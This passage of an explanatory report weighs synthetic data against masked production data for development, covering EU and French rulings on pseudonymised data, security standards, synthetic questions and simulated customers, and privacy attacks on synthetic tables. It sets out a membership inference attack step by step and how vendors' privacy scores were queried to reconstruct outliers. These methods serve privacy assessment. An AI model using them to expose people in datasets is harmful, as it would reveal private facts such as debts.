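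The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (4 September 2025) confirmed that coding can prevent a recipient from identifying the people behind the data. But an organisation must tell people who will receive their data when it collects the data, and at that point it can identify them. So the SRB had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not those comments were personal data for Deloitte. The Court also held that an opinion always relates to the person who expressed it. It did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone, and sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling interprets the data protection law for EU institutions, which uses the same concept of personal data as the GDPR.

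So if the telecom company gives a university coded rows for the university's own research, the company must tell Ingrid Vos, even if the university could never identify her. The ruling doesn't help the company's churn team, because the company has the vault.

IQVIA, a health data company, soon tried to use the judgment in its defence. Its French subsidiary runs two databases for medical studies, with records on tens of millions of people. About 14,000 pharmacies supply one database, and several thousand doctors supply the other. After a television report, patients complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. IQVIA argued that the records were anonymous and that data protection law did not apply. The CNIL disagreed and fined the subsidiary €5 million on 26 May 2026.

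The CNIL's *Health data* (2026) explains that each patient had a single code that let IQVIA follow their treatment over time. The records included year of birth, gender, the family doctor and prescriptions, and the doctors' database added details such as marital status, number of children, weight and sick leave. Someone could identify a patient by combining these details with public information. The EDPB's draft guidelines also warn that re-identification is more likely to succeed against individual records with many detailed attributes. The fine was for how IQVIA handled personal data. It had broken the conditions of its permits, for example by not regularly analysing the access logs, and none of the four pharmacies that inspectors visited had told customers where their data went. Pharmacy software also passed on data about customers who had refused.

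ActuIA's *The CNIL Fines IQVIA €5 Million* attributes the outcome instead to IQVIA holding the keys to the codes, and concludes that all 102 operators of such databases in France are exposed. The CNIL's account does not mention keys, and the sentence ActuIA quotes from the decision is about the risk of linking records. If the keys were decisive, the telecom company could delete its vault and treat the masked table as anonymous. Under the CNIL's reasoning it could not, because 312 months of invoices under one code can still be linked to Ingrid Vos.

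### Rules for test data in ISO 27001 and the card industry

Many companies also follow security standards that customers or business partners insist on. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, calls for separate development, test and production environments, masking in line with the company's own policies, and care in selecting, protecting and managing test information. A company can leave out a measure if it justifies the omission in writing. The companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, gives more specific advice: require a new authorisation each time someone copies production data into a test environment, log the copying, remove or mask sensitive values, and delete the data as soon as the test is over. Digi, which forgot its test copy for almost 18 months, would have avoided its problem by deleting the copy when the test ended.

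The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is much stricter. Companies that handle card payments may not use live card numbers in a pre-production environment unless it meets all the requirements that apply to the live card systems. For most teams this is effectively a ban, because protecting a test server to that level costs more than avoiding the real numbers. Avoiding them is also easy, because card numbers follow a published rule and payment companies can hand out test numbers that behave like real ones. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a complaint about a double bill, and the standard doesn't cover the hospital stay in Tomás Ferreira's message.

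## Synthetic data: which development tasks it can do

A row of synthetic data need not describe a real person, whereas every row of a masked table still describes a real customer. *Making it up carefully* (Robertson, 2026) traces the idea of synthetic data to the Harvard statistician Donald Rubin, who in 1993 was looking for a way to protect people's privacy in data from the 1990 US census. How well synthetic records can replace real ones depends on the task and on how much real data went into making them.

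### From hand-written rules to deep generators

Hand-written rules can generate synthetic data without any real data. A programmer might write rules that pick one of the company's ten plans, charge its price, and make every invoice total equal the sum of its lines. She can produce as many rows as she likes, including invoices for a tariff that doesn't start until January. But the rules contain only what she thought of. If she also writes a rule that customers who often phone support are more likely to cancel, a churn model trained on these rows will learn that link because she put it in the data.

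A language model can invent records from a schema, a list of the tables and columns with the values each column may hold. It adds general knowledge, such as that landline customers tend to be older, and it can write a hundred complaints about double bills in a few minutes. It doesn't know how many of this company's customers cancel or why, so it guesses. Developers can improve the guesses by including real rows in the prompt, as *Risk In Context* (2025) did with 32, 64 or 128 rows. If 1% of customers cancel, 128 random rows include about one cancellation on average, and there is a 28% chance that they include none. Putting real rows in the prompt also gives them to whoever runs the model.

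Statistical generators start from counts in the real table. The simplest kind draws each column separately, which gives the right number of people born in the 1930s and the right number of mobile plans but no connection between the two. A Bayesian network does better because it records which columns depend on which others. The program draws a birth decade, then a plan from those held by people born in that decade, then a bill from the bills for that plan.

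Each extra link in the diagram needs more data. Combining birth decade, plan and two-digit area leaves only about 25 telecom customers per combination, so the estimated shares are rough. Adding the number of months as a customer leaves most combinations empty and many others with a single person, whom the generator would more or less copy. A statistical generator therefore has to leave some links out, and the synthetic data won't reproduce those relationships.

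Deep generators are neural networks that learn the connections without a diagram. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) explains the two best-known designs. In a generative adversarial network, one network turns random numbers into rows while another learns to tell them from real rows, and training continues until the second network often gets it wrong. For a diffusion model, a program adds noise to real rows step by step, and the model learns to undo it. The model can then start from pure noise and produce a new row. *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (2026) names CTGAN as an adversarial generator for tables and TabDDPM as a diffusion one. It also lists autoencoders such as TVAE, which learn to compress rows and rebuild them, and language models adapted to tables.

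These generators can pick up combinations that a simple diagram would miss, but they don't reliably obey rules that every real row follows. In *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort*, Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on patient records from Andalusia, using an autoencoder combined with adversarial training. Every real patient had diabetes, yet about 8% of the generated ones had no diabetes diagnosis and about 2% had no recorded sex. The researchers discarded 12% of the generated patients on average. A generator trained on the telecom company's invoices could produce some whose lines don't add up to the total, and the billing assistant would then have to explain bills that could not occur.

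Fitting a generator to customer records is itself processing of personal data, as Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*. Generating data from rules or schema prompts avoids this, as long as nobody copies real values into them.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

The most common usefulness test, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), is to train a model on synthetic records and then measure how well it predicts real ones. For the churn model, it would go like this:

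1. The company sets aside 40,000 of its 200,000 customers, 400 of whom cancel in the following month.
2. It fits a generator to the other 160,000 and produces 160,000 synthetic customers.
3. It trains one churn model on the 160,000 real customers and an identical one on the synthetic customers.
4. Both models rank the 40,000 people set aside, and the company counts how many of the 400 are among the 2,000 ranked highest.

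These results are invented:

| | Trained on real customers | Trained on synthetic customers | List drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Departing customers found | 120 of 400 | 104 of 400 | 20 of 400 |
| Of these, with a landline plan | 12 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen customer who leaves above a randomly chosen customer who stays. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Accuracy would be useless here, since a model that predicts nobody will leave is right 99% of the time.

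The synthetic version finds 13% fewer departing customers, which the company might accept. But for landline customers such as Ingrid Vos, it barely beats a random list. Only 40 landline customers leave, so the gap could be partly due to chance, and the company should repeat the test with several synthetic tables.

A model trained on synthetic data must be tested on records from real people that were not used to train the generator. Testing it on synthetic records tends to overstate its performance. *Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis* reports that prediction models scored better on synthetic trial patients than on real ones because the synthetic data had fewer outliers and simpler patterns.

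### Gaps in published tests

The tests below all measure AUC on real records:

| Data | Trained on real | Trained on synthetic | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andalusian diabetes patients | 0.73 | 0.70 | Adversarial autoencoder |
| US health survey | 0.818 | 0.797 | CTGAN |
| Adult (US census records) | 0.915 | 0.836 | CTGAN |
| Adult | 0.915 | 0.909 | TabDDPM |
| Bank customers | 0.947 | 0.830 | TVAE |
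| Bank customers | 0.947 | 0.942 | TabDDPM |

In the Andalusian test, the largest, Ortuño and colleagues used the records of 908,673 people. They fitted the generator to 80% of them and produced 800,000 synthetic patients, which took more than three and a half days per run. They then trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would develop chronic kidney disease. It scored 0.73 with real data and 0.70 with synthetic data, which they describe as a loss of about 4%, within a 5% limit suggested by earlier work. This understates the loss, because a worthless model already scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the synthetic version lost about an eighth of the real-data score.

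The figures for Adult and the bank come from *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025), which compares its own generator with rivals. The ranking depends on the dataset. CTGAN lost 0.079 on Adult but only 0.013 on the bank data, while TVAE lost 0.026 on Adult and 0.117 on the bank data. SMOTE, a much older method that creates rows by interpolating between a real row and one of its nearest neighbours, came within 0.01 of real data on both. Rows made that way stay very close to real people, so a high usefulness score is not evidence of privacy. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) found across 48 datasets that higher-quality synthetic data leaked more.

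For small tables, a simple generator may be the better choice. *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) fitted generators from two free software libraries to 1,000 real rows, then scored prediction models trained on the synthetic data, with 1 meaning as good as real data. A Bayesian network reached 0.97, while other generators scored below zero.

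The health survey result comes from *SynthCraft*, which also tested another generator, ADS-GAN, and got 0.781. The test was small, and the plausible range for the model trained on real data was 0.773 to 0.859, so it doesn't establish that either generator's data reduced performance, or that any reduction was small.

Many teams hope adding synthetic rows to their real ones will improve a model. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* reviewed 37 health studies, in which this was the most frequent use of synthetic data. Adding synthetic rows made no difference in Andalusia or with the US health survey. Ortuño and colleagues think their real data already contained all the model could learn, and that the method may still help where records are scarce. The telecom company would have no reason to try it on the whole table, but might try it for a new plan with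 300 customers.

### Small groups and rare events

*Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) shows how misleading average accuracy can be. On one of its benchmarks, a model trained on real data was 93.1% accurate, and one trained on synthetic data with independently drawn columns was 88.3% accurate. But the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.64 to zero because the second model found no positive cases. Training on data from a generator that assumes simple bell-curve relationships between columns reduced accuracy by less than four points, yet F1 still fell to 0.20.

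Losses also differ between groups of people. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, with about ten white people for every Black person. They produced synthetic versions with several statistical generators and trained models to predict income. The table shows two of the generators, AIM and the simpler MST, without differential privacy:

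| Generator | Measure | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one for everybody | Distortion | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, one for everybody | AUC points lost | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| MST, one for everybody | Distortion | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, one for everybody | AUC points lost | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| MST, one per group | Distortion | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
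| MST, one per group | AUC points lost | 7.3 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 11.4 |

Distortion here means the average difference between real and synthetic shares for pairs of columns. If 60% of a group own their home and 40% rent, and the synthetic data has 50% of each, the distortion is 10 percentage points. An AUC point is 0.01 of AUC.

AIM distorted the records of Black people more than three times as much as those of white people, yet predictions for Black people worsened only somewhat more. With MST, predictions worsened more for white women than for Black men. Fitting a separate generator to each group more than halved MST's distortion of Black men's records but doubled the loss in prediction for them. So a company can't infer how well the final model will serve a group from the overall gap or from how realistic the group's rows look. It has to test the model on real records from that group. Differential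 privacy increases the loss further. At the strictest setting in the study, AIM's overall loss rose from 0.9 to 1.3 points.

Andrey and colleagues also used artificial populations to find the causes of such differences. A small group supplies fewer examples, so every estimate about it is rougher. A group whose characteristics are linked in a more complicated way is reproduced less accurately when the generator's diagram is too simple. The two problems can add up, because a generator may use the diagram that fits the majority. Suppose most telecom customers leave when a discount ends, but elderly customers leave when they move in with their children. A generator that can link only one column to "Cancelled" will use the discount.

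In Andalusia, the generator's errors grew sharply for diagnoses that fewer than 5% of patients had. For some pairs of rare diseases, patients with one were more likely to have the other in reality but less likely in the synthetic data. The telecom company's 1% monthly cancellation rate is well below 5%, although the company could fit a separate generator to the customers who left. *Position* (2026) notes that people with rare characteristics are also the easiest to re-identify.

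The quality of a synthetic table also depends on chance. Ortuño and colleagues ran the same generator on the same data five times. In the real records, women get more diagnoses than men as young adults, fewer in middle age and more again in old age. One run reproduced this pattern closely. Another produced fluctuations that made no medical sense, although it had the best score for preserving links between columns. A team that generates one table and looks only at the standard scores wouldn't know whether its table had similar errors. Someone at the telecom company could list three or four well-known patterns, such as the peak in customer departures at the end of a 24-month contract, and check each synthetic table for them.

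A company learns nothing more about a rare group by generating more rows. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers on a particular plan and 100 of them cancel. The true cancellation rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. An analyst who generates a million synthetic customers on that plan and applies the usual formula will get a range of 0.98% to 1.02%, even though the estimate is still based on the same 100 cancellations. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes it as a known result that standard formulas applied to synthetic data give severely misleading confidence intervals.

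Some evidence from medical imaging points the other way. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection in Disease* (2026) used 71,037 real images as the reference for how well disease classifiers work on each group of patients. It then estimated the same figures from a smaller set of 16,761 real images and from 71,037 generated ones. The generated images gave better estimates for groups with fewer than 200 images in the small set, such as women over 80, but the real images were better where there were enough of them. Group size matters because a very small real sample can be unrepresentative by chance, while generated images reflect the generator's errors. Generated images can help with small groups because the generator learns what a scan looks like from all patients and has to learn from the small group only how its scans differ.

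### Synthetic questions for the billing assistant

The team needs questions to test the billing assistant. Assistants like it usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant passages in the company's documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Another language model can read the tariffs and terms of service and write as many questions about them as the team needs, each with a known source. Researchers have checked whether teams make the same choices with such questions as with real ones.

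*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared how human and synthetic questions rank systems on four document collections. Each collection had about 100 human questions and 100 generated by GPT-4o, and in two of them the human questions came from real users of a software company's assistants. Human and synthetic questions ranked the systems similarly when the systems differed in how many passages the search component passed on. When the systems differed in which language model wrote the answers, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. One possible reason is that some models happen to write in the same style as the synthetic reference answers. Each ranking covered only four or five systems, so swapping a single pair changes the result noticeably.

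Kucia and Gawlik (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* that synthetic questions could also give a misleading picture of the search component. They tested a chatbot for students at the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently wanted answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 and were sometimes as short as "Timetable?".

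| | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| No single page answers the question | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the first five, fastest search | 82% | 53% |
| Right page among the first five, slowest search | 90% | 53% |

A team with only the synthetic questions would have picked the slowest method, which took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 0.33 and was no better on the students' questions. It did best on the synthetic questions because it added keyword matching, which works well on long questions full of keywords. When Van Elburg and colleagues varied the number of passages, extra passages helped with both kinds of question. Synthetic questions seem safe for choices that don't depend on how people phrase things.

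The students' questions were also concentrated on a few topics. A program that returned the same five popular pages for every question would have matched the best search method. Nearly half the questions needed live information or details about the student, or were too vague to answer. A question generated from a document always has an answer in that document, so a set of these synthetic questions can't show how the chatbot handles questions the documents don't answer. The billing assistant will get such questions every day from customers who write things like "why so much??"

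Kucia and Gawlik got real questions without using production data by asking people for them. The telecom company could do the same with a hundred volunteers, or ask its support staff to write down the questions they heard that morning, leaving out names.

Synthetic queries can be a poor guide to how a search system will handle real traffic. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search function of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They compared 1,000 searches from its logs with three sets of 1,000 synthetic ones, which OpenAI models wrote in different styles. They measured how often a basic search finds nothing, so that a language model has to rewrite the query. This happened with over 90% of the synthetic queries but only 27.8% of the real ones. People type short phrases that match article titles, while generated queries use a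 wider vocabulary. Rewriting the synthetic queries as short keyword phrases did not remove the difference. Always using the most elaborate method would have taken 96 seconds per answer instead of 37.

### Simulated customers

Developers of conversational assistants often use another language model to play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 airline and shopping tasks with a customer service agent, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

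The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and rarely got angry when the agent made a mistake. By this standard, Tomás Ferreira, who gave his customer number, dates and refund instructions in one message, writes more like a simulator than like most customers. Four models trained specifically to imitate users made the agent look worse than people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task. In a small trial, telling simulators to behave more like real people made some of their habits more realistic but the overall match worse.

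The benchmark's automatic scoring, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, was a separate problem. Participants judged 71% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successes, and a third of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing which model played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. They then chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each level, on which simulated customers succeeded in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of attempts. The average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, and it was 45.2% with people in the US, but the two rates differed by an average of 15 points when compared level by level. On tasks where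 simulated customers always failed, 31% of people succeeded, and on tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, 39% of people did.

Part of the difference on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 15% has a 44% chance of failing all five trial runs, so some of the "impossible" tasks were difficult but possible. This selection method doesn't explain why the medium tasks went worse with people.

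The agent also succeeded less often for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than for white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among people over 55, the rates were 33% and 52%. Simulated customers were also a less reliable guide for the speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested its assistant only on simulated customers would have no reason to suspect these problems.

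Both studies mostly kept the agent fixed and varied the customers. They show that tests with simulated customers give inaccurate success rates for an agent, but they don't show how often such tests would rank the worse of two agents higher. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many versions of an agent with simulated customers, then having people try a smaller set of tasks to check whether the versions rank in the same order.

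### What banks say about their synthetic customers

Wright (2026), in *Banks Send in the Clones*, reports that U.S. Bank uses synthetic audiences to model groups such as wealthy households and test marketing messages on them before a campaign. JPMorgan Chase generates synthetic financial data to simulate market behaviour, and NatWest, Monzo and Santander are exploring synthetic data for training AI models. A simulated wealthy household is a language model playing a role, while synthetic transactions for training are rows in a table, which a bank can check with the test described above.

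The article gives no figures on how often synthetic customers reacted as real ones later did. Those figures matter because Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users gave more positive feedback than people. Users simulated by GPT-5.1 expressed much more willingness to use the agent again than the human participants did. Zhou and colleagues studied customer service, and a bank's simulator may be better tuned, but a marketing department learns little from a synthetic audience that mostly approves.

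Mudit Gupta, a consultant at EY, told Wright that synthetic data helps banks test products against rare situations, but that it can also leak sensitive information and repeat old biases in a form that is harder to detect. However, PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026), a summary of Wright's article, describes the synthetic profiles as free of the compliance risks of real customer data. That is true of profiles invented from general knowledge, but doubtful if a generator fitted to customer accounts produced them.

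Both articles also link the trend to AI Live Testing, a UK Financial Conduct Authority programme in which several of these banks take part. The uses PYMNTS lists are payments by AI agents, money-laundering detection and customer identity checks. None of these uses involves synthetic customers, so the programme is weak evidence that the regulator supports the practice.

### Task by task

Hand-written rules can generate the rows needed to check that code runs, with the right columns, formats and links. *Generating Benchmark Health Data Using a Tabular Diffusion Transformer* (2026) presents generated health tables as a basis for developing and testing machine-learning programs without exposing patients' records.

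The case for using synthetic data in load tests and demonstrations rests more on reasoning than on experiments. A load test measures how a system handles volume, and the company can generate 24 million invoices to simulate ten times its yearly business, a volume no copy of production could provide. The proportions must be realistic, though. If a real business customer has 5,000 phone lines and every synthetic customer has only one, the test will miss the slowest query. In a demonstration, an invented customer with a double bill and matching invoices lets a manager see whether the assistant explains the bill correctly, though she can't compare the answer with a case she remembers.

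Synthetic tables can also help a team choose a model's settings, such as how many decision trees to combine. *Synthics* (2026) generated datasets without any real records and found that settings ranked in much the same order on them as on real data. Choosing the settings that did best on synthetic data sacrificed little accuracy on real data, partly because many settings performed about equally well.

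Synthetic data is less suited to measuring error rates. Ambuj Tewari, a statistics professor at the University of Michigan, recommends it for training but told Robertson that "final performance and safety evaluation needs to happen in the real world".

Synthetic data is weakest at revealing problems that nobody has thought of. Nobody can write those problems into rules or prompts, and they are often missing from the data used to fit a generator, because researchers clean the real table first. Ortuño and colleagues began with 1,062,550 patients and left out about 154,000 before fitting anything, some because their sex or age was not recorded properly. A hospital system would still have to handle those patients.

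| Task | Does synthetic data work? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that code runs | Suffices. Hand-written rules are enough | Streams' function tests on generated patients |
| Integration tests | Suffices for known formats and links, and misses unknown oddities | Invented records worked for Streams' alerts, but only real ones revealed faults in the hospital's data |
| Load tests | Suffices if sizes and proportions are realistic | Reasoning; search speed in the German face recognition test did not depend on who was in the photos |
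| Demonstrations | Suffices to show what the system does, but says little about its accuracy | Reasoning only |
| Training a model on tables | Helps, and can come close to real data for common cases. Risky for rare events and small groups | Ortuño and colleagues; Andrey and colleagues |
| Choosing between models or settings | Helps with settings. Can mislead when the result depends on how people write | *Synthics*; van Elburg and colleagues; Kucia and Gawlik |
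| Estimating error rates | Usually misleads. Can help for groups with very few real cases | Zhou and colleagues; Seshadri and colleagues; the comparison of medical images |
| Finding unknown failures | Misleads if it is the only test | No single page answered 49% of the students' questions in Warsaw, while every synthetic question had such a page |

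## Synthetic data: how much it reveals about real people

Researchers disagree about how much a generator fitted to the customer table reveals about real customers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible", since the original records are no longer in the data. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) quote and dispute this claim in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, and experiments since 2020 support them. The risk is small for most people but can be large for those with unusual records.

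### Why unusual customers leave traces

If the telecom company deleted Tomás Ferreira's row before fitting its generator, the fitted generator would hardly change, because hundreds of other customers of about his age pay €18 for the same mobile plan. Without Ingrid Vos's row, the generator might never produce a customer in her late eighties with 312 months of service. If such a customer appears in the synthetic table, she is probably there because of Vos's row.

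The clearest trace a real person can leave in synthetic data is a value that nobody else has. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Adult dataset, a public extract from US census records in which only one person's native country is "Holland-Netherlands". When the researchers fitted CTGAN to data that included this person, 92% of the synthetic tables contained the value, and when they left the person out, none did. Somebody who knows a Dutch person who might be in the original data can check by searching the synthetic table for that value. The telecom table has the same weakness if only one customer is still on a discontinued tariff.

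Deleting such values helps, but combinations of ordinary values can also identify people, because a statistical generator more or less copies a customer who is the only one with a particular combination. Neural networks can memorise whole records, and Ganev and De Cristofaro note that the networks may have to memorise some unusual ones to be accurate. A generator has to learn from the few customers like Ingrid Vos to reproduce how they behave.

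### A membership inference attack, step by step

Suppose the company gives a university a synthetic version of its records on 2,000 customers who are behind with their bills, and a letting agency gets hold of it. The agency wants to know whether someone who has applied for a flat is one of the 2,000. This is a membership inference attack. In the version that Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) developed in *Synthetic Data*, it would go like this:

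1. The agency collects records of similar people, such as its past applicants.
2. It draws many samples of 2,000 from them, fits the same kind of generator to each sample and produces a synthetic table each time.
3. It adds the applicant's row to every sample and repeats the process.
4. It reduces each synthetic table to a set of figures, such as averages, how often each value occurs and how strongly the columns are linked.
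5. It trains a model to tell from these figures whether the applicant's row was in the sample.
6. It runs the model on the university's table and gets a yes or a no.

The agency must already know most of the applicant's row. It learns only that the applicant is in the data, which here means the applicant is in debt. The same attack on a synthetic table of all 200,000 customers would reveal only which phone company someone uses.

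Two rates describe how good an attack is. The true positive rate is the share of members (people whose records are in the training data) to whom the attack answers yes. The false positive rate is the share of non-members to whom it also answers yes. Take an attack with rates of 10% and 0.1%, and 100,000 candidates of whom 1% are members:

members flagged: 1,000 × 10% = 100

non-members flagged: 99,000 × 0.1% = 99

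share of positive verdicts that are right: 100 / 199 ≈ 50%

The attack misses 900 of the 1,000 members, but an applicant it flags is 50 times as likely to be in debt as one the agency picks at random. It also wrongly flags 99 applicants, who might lose a flat over debts they don't have.

The result depends heavily on what share of the candidates are members. In most experiments half are, and when the same attack labels a candidate a member, it would then be right 99% of the time. If only one candidate in 10,000 were a member, those labels would be right 1% of the time.

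### Random people and outliers

Stadler and colleagues tested the attack on Adult and on records of hospital stays in Texas. They fitted three generators without differential privacy to 1,000 records at a time and gave the attacker 10,000 similar records. In each dataset, they targeted five randomly chosen people and five outliers, such as patients with extremely high hospital charges. They measured the attacker's advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

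For the random people, the advantage was close to 0. For four of the five hospital outliers, it averaged more than 0.2 across the three generators. For one of them, the advantage with CTGAN was above 0.995, about the same as if the researchers had published the real data.

No one could have predicted which outliers would be exposed. Even with the simplest generator, which draws each column separately, the attacker's highest advantage on the Adult dataset rose from 0.36 to more than 0.68 when the attacker looked at links between columns instead of simple averages. The most exposed person also changed.

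The researchers also masked the hospital data with rules published by the English health service, which group categories, cap extreme amounts, delete rare rows and enforce k-anonymity with k = 10. Masking fully protected some outliers by deleting their rows, but left an attacker with an advantage of 0.7 or more against others. Synthetic data from a Bayesian network lowered that advantage to 0.52 at most, but raised it to 0.38 for one patient whom masking had hidden completely. The experiment covers only ten people per dataset, so it can't show how common such cases are. It does show that a company can predict the effect of masking much better than that of synthetic data, because it can see which rows the rules delete.

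### Why distance checks give false comfort

Many teams don't measure privacy. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues cite a review of 92 papers on synthetic medical data, of which 78 concerned uses meant to protect privacy and only 39 measured it. Teams that do measure it often rely on the distance to the closest record. The telecom company would measure how far each synthetic customer is from the most similar customer in the training data, adding up the differences across all columns, and then do the same for real customers it had held back. The synthetic table passes if its closest 5% of customers are no closer to the training data than the closest 5% of held-back customers.

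In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) examined 12 synthetic data vendors and found that all used similarity-based checks or filters. Five offered no differential privacy. Almost all claimed to comply with laws such as the GDPR.

The researchers constructed tables that pass the check but are clearly not private. If the telecom company published its 40,000 held-back customers unchanged and called them synthetic, the table would pass, because the check would be comparing those customers with themselves. The check can also miss near-copies of a small number of people. In a table of 160,000 synthetic rows, the closest 5% are 8,000 rows, so near-copies of the 100 most unusual customers would barely affect the result.

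Yao and colleagues found the same kind of failure with ordinary generators. They combined three generators with three datasets, and in seven of the nine combinations every synthetic table passed the test. They then attacked the tables and measured the AUC for each person, meaning the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a table made with that person's record than to one made without it. For a Bayesian network fitted to 1,000 Adult records, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54 of them. Every table still passed when the test compared the closest 1% or 10% instead of 5%. In a combination where 12% of the tables failed, the attacks worked equally well on those that passed.

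The Dutch record shows why. The check adds up the differences across 15 columns, so one revealing value has little effect on the total, and the synthetic rows containing "Holland-Netherlands" weren't the closest to the real person's row. The check can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that synthetic rows will lie very close to real ones wherever real people resemble each other. For example, thousands of telecom customers have the same €18 plan, so a synthetic customer identical to one of them reveals nothing.

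Privacy scores can leak information about the real data. Some vendors let users add rows to a synthetic table and see how the scores change. Ganev and De Cristofaro added a target's row and checked whether the number of exact matches with the training data rose, which meant the person was in the data. This test took two requests and was always right. In a longer attack, they submitted rows from sparse regions of the data and used the reported distances to the training data to change one column at a time until the distance was zero. With up to 5,000 requests per generator, they reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data. Differential privacy in the generator did not prevent this, because the vendor's software computed the scores on the real data without adding noise.

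### Running many attacks at once

In a later, larger comparison called Synth-MIA, Ward and colleagues ran 13 attacks against nine generators on 48 datasets and reported the most successful attack for each synthetic table. The attackers knew only the synthetic table and, in some cases, a set of similar records. The most common distance measure explained about 5% of the variation in leakage between tables. Smaller training tables tended to leak more.

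At a false positive rate of zero, the best attack detected between 2.6% and 5.3% of members on average, depending on the generator. Part of that is probably chance, because with a dataset of 1,000 rows, the test uses only 100 non-members to count false positives. An attack that assigns scores at random will rank about 1% of members above all 100 of them, and the best of 13 such attacks will reach about 3%. The highest figure, for a generator called RealTabFormer, is harder to attribute to chance.

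A second study, *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025), examined 2,565 synthetic tables from 57 datasets. The attack that most often performed best did so in only 16% of cases. On tables from one generator, pairs of attacks often gave different answers for 20% to 40% of the people. An attacker therefore does better by combining several attacks, for example by majority vote. A random combination beat a random single attack in 90.6% of cases. A vendor that tests its product with one attack will usually underestimate the risk.

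The strongest attacks take too long for most companies to use as a test, because they require fitting the generator about 1,200 times for a single target. The generator for the Andalusian diabetes patients took more than three and a half days per run, so an audit for one patient would take over eleven years on the same equipment. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) propose a faster test in *ReMIA*. The telecom company would split its customers into two halves, fit a generator to each and produce two synthetic tables. It would then train a model to distinguish the tables and run it on the real customers. If the model can predict which half a customer came from, the generator has passed on information about individuals.

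The table shows some of their results on Adult as AUC in per cent, where 50 is no better than guessing. Each generator learned from 1,000 records. PrivBayes is a Bayesian network with differential privacy, and a lower ε means more protection.

| Generator | Distance check | ReMIA | Strong attack on the most unusual record | Strong attack on a typical record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 76 | 79 | 83 | 82 |
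| SynthPop | 57 | 67 | 79 | 67 |
| Aindo's own generator | 48 | 60 | 63 | 54 |
| CTGAN | 13 | 53 | 59 | 54 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 34 | 61 | 80 | 66 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 1 | 51 | 51 | 50 |

ReMIA detected a risk in 24 of 33 combinations of generator and dataset, compared with 3 for the distance check. But its scores barely correlated (0.17) with those of the strong attack on the most unusual record. The company could use it to compare generators, but would still have to test the risk to its most unusual customers separately.

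### What attackers can realistically do

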